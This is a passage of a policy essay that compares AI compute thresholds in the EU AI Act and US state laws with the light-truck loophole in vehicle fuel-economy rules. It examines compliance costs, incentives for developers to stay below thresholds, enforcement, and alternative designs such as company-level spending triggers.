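The shares differ so much because The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips and pays a year's salaries for each model. That overstates the cost of one model, since the chips can train later models too. The rental price understates that cost because it leaves out staff and failed experiments. Other estimates are closer to the rental price. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros, and *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of California's law, puts the cost of a run of 10^26 in the high tens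 of millions of dollars.

Compliance may also cost more than The Future Society expected. Its estimate was based on a draft, and the final Act added duties such as reporting incidents. Official estimates of paperwork also tend to be unreliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the example of a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or 333 per company if 15 had to report. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even the higher figure is about 0.6 per cent of the $140 million rental price of a 10^26 run.

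### How many models would stay below the line?

Staying below the EU's line would save a developer about $1 million in compliance, but it would mean training a weaker model. Suppose that without the law a company would train with 1.4 × 10^25 operations, using computing power that costs $19.6 million to rent. Cutting the run to 10^25 saves $5.6 million. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount to the company, the weaker model is worth about $6.6 million less. The company loses about $1 million from the cut, which roughly cancels what it saves on compliance.

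On these assumptions, a company that had planned a model using between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations would do better to stop at 10^25, and one planning a larger model would comply. With The Future Society's much higher chip costs, the upper limit falls to 1.1 × 10^25. If 30 models would otherwise have been spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26, about 4 to 15 per cent of them, or roughly one to four models, would stay below 10^25. That share is similar to the tenth of Japanese models that manufacturers made heavier. At the rental price, about nine of the 30 would stay below 10^25 if the duties cost five times as much.

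Most developers would not stay in this band for long. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company whose spending grows that fast would pass through the band in less than five months. The threshold would therefore delay or trim a few models, a small effect compared with the removal of the station wagon.

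The same reasoning predicts a much larger response among makers of high-risk systems, which the EU defines by intended use. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for such a system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. That would raise the cost of a $1 million tool for screening job applicants by more than half. Rewriting the instructions to say that the tool only organises applications costs almost nothing, like making the PT Cruiser's rear seats removable. If category shifting becomes common in AI, it will probably start with high-risk systems, after the rules take effect in December 2027.

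### Enforcement

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. On a $140 million training run, those maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million. A developer could treat the present maximum as a fee, as some luxury carmakers did with the CAFE penalty, though it would still face bad publicity.

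Few developers are likely to need that option. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Large developers already do much of what these laws require, so they gain little by avoiding them. Illinois, which has joined California and New York in passing a frontier law, also requires outside evaluations, so its law should provoke somewhat more resistance.

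The EU has stronger powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale as well as fine their providers. The power to restrict sales is more like EPA's certificate, which carmakers needed to sell a vehicle at all, than like the CAFE penalty. If enforcement matters as much in AI as it did for cars, developers will pay more attention to the EU's threshold than to California's, and some may withhold a model from Europe instead of making it smaller.

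### Definitions that outlast their purpose

Most of the 1977 tests for classifying a vehicle as a light truck still apply through model year 2027. NHTSA did not sign a rule to change them until September 2026, after Congress had cut the penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero. Streetsblog USA's *Buttigieg's New Emissions Standards Fail to Close the Infamous Light Truck Loophole* (2022) reports that safety advocates who had hoped the Biden administration would act were disappointed. By then half of all new vehicles were SUVs, and nearly every company had invested in products that relied on the old definition.

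Export limits on supercomputers suggest a refinement. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the government raised that limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million, as foreign manufacturers began to sell faster machines. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that beat most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. But the government kept using this measure until 2006.

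Officials readily changed the number when American exporters wanted a higher one, but they kept the measure long after it had stopped working. Regulators will probably treat AI thresholds the same way, raising them more readily than they lower them and seldom switching to a different measure. The Commission's delay in updating its threshold is only weak evidence of this so far. Bertuzzi notes that the threshold reflects the technology of 2023, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and a regulator can reasonably want some experience before it changes a rule. An unchanged threshold in 2030 would be stronger evidence.

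### New lines from old repairs

When NHTSA ended the removable-seat test, manufacturers used folding third rows to qualify vehicles as trucks. When it replaced the flat standard with footprint targets, it stopped rewarding manufacturers for making cars smaller and began rewarding them for making cars larger. The proposal behind the 2026 rule set another threshold. According to S&P Global, a vehicle could count as a truck if its payload and towing score exceeded 5,500 pounds and it either had four-wheel drive, had a GVWR above 6,000 pounds or met the off-road criteria. Towing counts for more than payload in this score, unlike in the formula for heavy pickups. S&P Global expects only some versions of the Chevrolet Tahoe, Ford Expedition and Toyota Sequoia to qualify, so a manufacturer could get the other versions classified as trucks by making the towing equipment standard.

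Lawmakers and regulators have already revised the thresholds they use to regulate AI. Critics of SB 1047 warned that as computing became cheaper, its limit of 10^26 operations would catch ordinary models, so legislators added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would then have had a reason to choose the lowest defensible price for their chips. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead, which gives a company approaching $500 million a reason to delay sales or book them through a partner. Both incentives are weak compared with the value of the sales themselves, but companies have responded to thresholds when the stakes were higher. After BIS added a limit on performance density to its chip export rules, Nvidia soon had a chip just under it.

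### Where the comparison fails

The light-truck category drew vehicles out of the stricter car category, whereas a fixed compute threshold draws more AI models into the strict category each year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of training at about $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. The EU's code of practice assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the EU AI Act, cites estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. The EU is therefore more likely to put too many models in its strict category than too few. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would then have less time for the most dangerous ones.

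CAFE also gave carmakers a reason to label crossovers as trucks, because each efficient crossover raised the truck fleet's average and so offset less efficient pickups. AI duties attach to a model or a firm, so a small model does not offset a large one, and developers have no reason to build models they would not otherwise sell, the way carmakers sometimes built small cars. They may want to call a major upgrade the same model, though, since a new model can bring new duties. Deciding what counts as new is difficult, because developers often build models by fine-tuning and combining older ones.

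Raising ground clearance reduced fuel economy somewhat, but many buyers liked a taller vehicle. A developer that cuts training compute, however, usually gets a less capable model, so a compute threshold is harder to game than the clearance tests, as long as capability continues to depend on training compute.

Officials also have more freedom in AI than NHTSA had with a vehicle that passed its tests, since the Commission can move a model across the EU's line in either direction. The US government has sometimes intervened without a line. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it has not specified. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

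When officials have discretion, a developer gains less by stopping just short of a published threshold. But the developer also loses some of the ability to plan that the 1977 truck tests gave automakers. Discretion also works only when officials use it promptly, which they did not do with Nvidia's H20.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds do not usually claim that compute measures danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and advises against using it to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Caputo (2025) explains that the filter appealed to regulators because training a large model takes so many chips and so much energy that governments can see who is doing it, and because the amount of compute roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. The filter also places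 the duties on a few big companies that can bear them, not on their customers.

Defenders of compute thresholds also think regulators should adjust the level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a threshold can be set above, at or below the level of the most advanced existing models. The right level depends partly on how quickly society adapts to new abilities, and a lower threshold may make sense if society adapts slowly.

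Critics reply that the filter selects the wrong models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that no existing threshold imposes a duty based on the computing a model does after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say they know of no research showing that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells AI models to businesses and has an interest in lighter rules, but that does not make its argument wrong.

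Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that bias, disinformation and misuse often come from models far below any threshold. It also warns that developers may favour less transparent models or move their training to countries with laxer rules. Moving would be of limited help, because the EU's duties cover models on its market wherever they were trained. New York's law likewise covers models that a company only deploys in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

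Defenders and critics of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. *Beyond Training* keeps the thresholds as a way to identify potentially capable models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a model's properties. The vehicle record supports the defenders on evasion, since compute is valuable and most developers would not give up much of it to stay under a threshold. It supports the critics on obsolescence, since NHTSA kept its proxies for decades after the market had changed. Much therefore depends on whether legislators will keep the thresholds current, and defenders ought to say who will update them and when.

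### Rule designs that weaken the incentive

Under a threshold, a developer that trims a run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 10^25 escapes the whole systemic-risk duty. If there were one category and the duty grew in proportion to compute, the same cut would reduce the cost of compliance by only a sixth. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes weighting compute by risk, and argues that carbon markets worked without perfect control. The Future Society wanted a tiered version, with binding duties from 10^24 operations. It called the cost at that level negligible, though compliance there could cost more than half as much as renting the chips.

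The vehicle record gives this design some support. In Jacobsen's simulation, a single standard for cars and trucks avoided nearly all the extra deaths that tighter separate standards caused. But the footprint curves, graded within each category, still rewarded a larger vehicle at every point on the slope and made manufacturers' response harder to detect. An AI duty would also need to be something that can vary by degree. A company can do more or less testing in proportion to its compute, but it either reports an incident or doesn't.

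A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes classifying models by performance instead of features, using their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming. A statistical method would weight the scores and combine them into one measure, and the enforcement authority would set the threshold by choosing a reference model. This measure is much closer to what the law is meant to regulate than a count of operations is, just as a towing rating is more informative about a truck than the presence of a folding seat.

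Classifying AI models by benchmark scores would still give developers an incentive to stay just below a threshold. Fuel economy also measures performance, and carmakers raised it by a tenth of a mile per gallon to avoid a higher step in the gas guzzler tax. An AI developer could avoid training a model on the skills the benchmarks test, or not try for a high score. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse danger in triggers based on dangerous abilities, which would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Carmakers did something similar when they reported only the one criterion they needed for the truck label. Benchmarks also become less useful as models solve them, so the authority would have to keep replacing them.

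The effect of adding criteria depends on how the law combines them. A vehicle needed to pass only one of NHTSA's tests to escape the car standard, so each added test was another way out. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a company can escape by staying below either. In the EU, additional criteria make escape harder, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds if its compute is too low. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, collected six studies, one of which proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model as one such ground.

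*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on LessWrong, would likewise start with the companies that spend the most and add others when they show advanced abilities, release a capable model for anyone to download, or have a model that people misuse. Escaping the law would be difficult because a company would have to avoid every trigger, but having several triggers also makes it harder for a small company to know in advance whether the law covers it.

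NHTSA promised to monitor its truck tests but set no date for doing so. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, must recommend updates to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Those updates take effect only if the legislature passes them. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer directly, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

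*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends frequent review but acknowledges that agencies often treat it as a formality. It also suggests writing a rule's purpose into the law, so that courts and officials can tell when a proxy no longer serves it. A review would have more force if the old definition expired unless renewed. Even a prompt revision shifts the incentive without removing it, as happened in Japan in 2009, when cars clustered at the new weight thresholds.

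Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies instead of individual models, covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties would apply to everything the company does, including how it guards its secrets and uses its models internally. A company with a budget of $1.2 billion would have to cut $200 million of research to escape rules that might cost it a few million.

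The fuel economy rules also applied to firms, but each firm had separate averages for cars and trucks. Classifying the PT Cruiser as a truck helped Chrysler only because of that separation. A single average for everything a company sold would have removed the benefit, which supports giving AI companies duties that do not depend on how they classify their products.

Companies might split up to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among the few firms able to build the most advanced models. But a rule for the biggest spenders will not cover models well behind the frontier, even if those become capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, and they admit that they have no very good answer to that problem.
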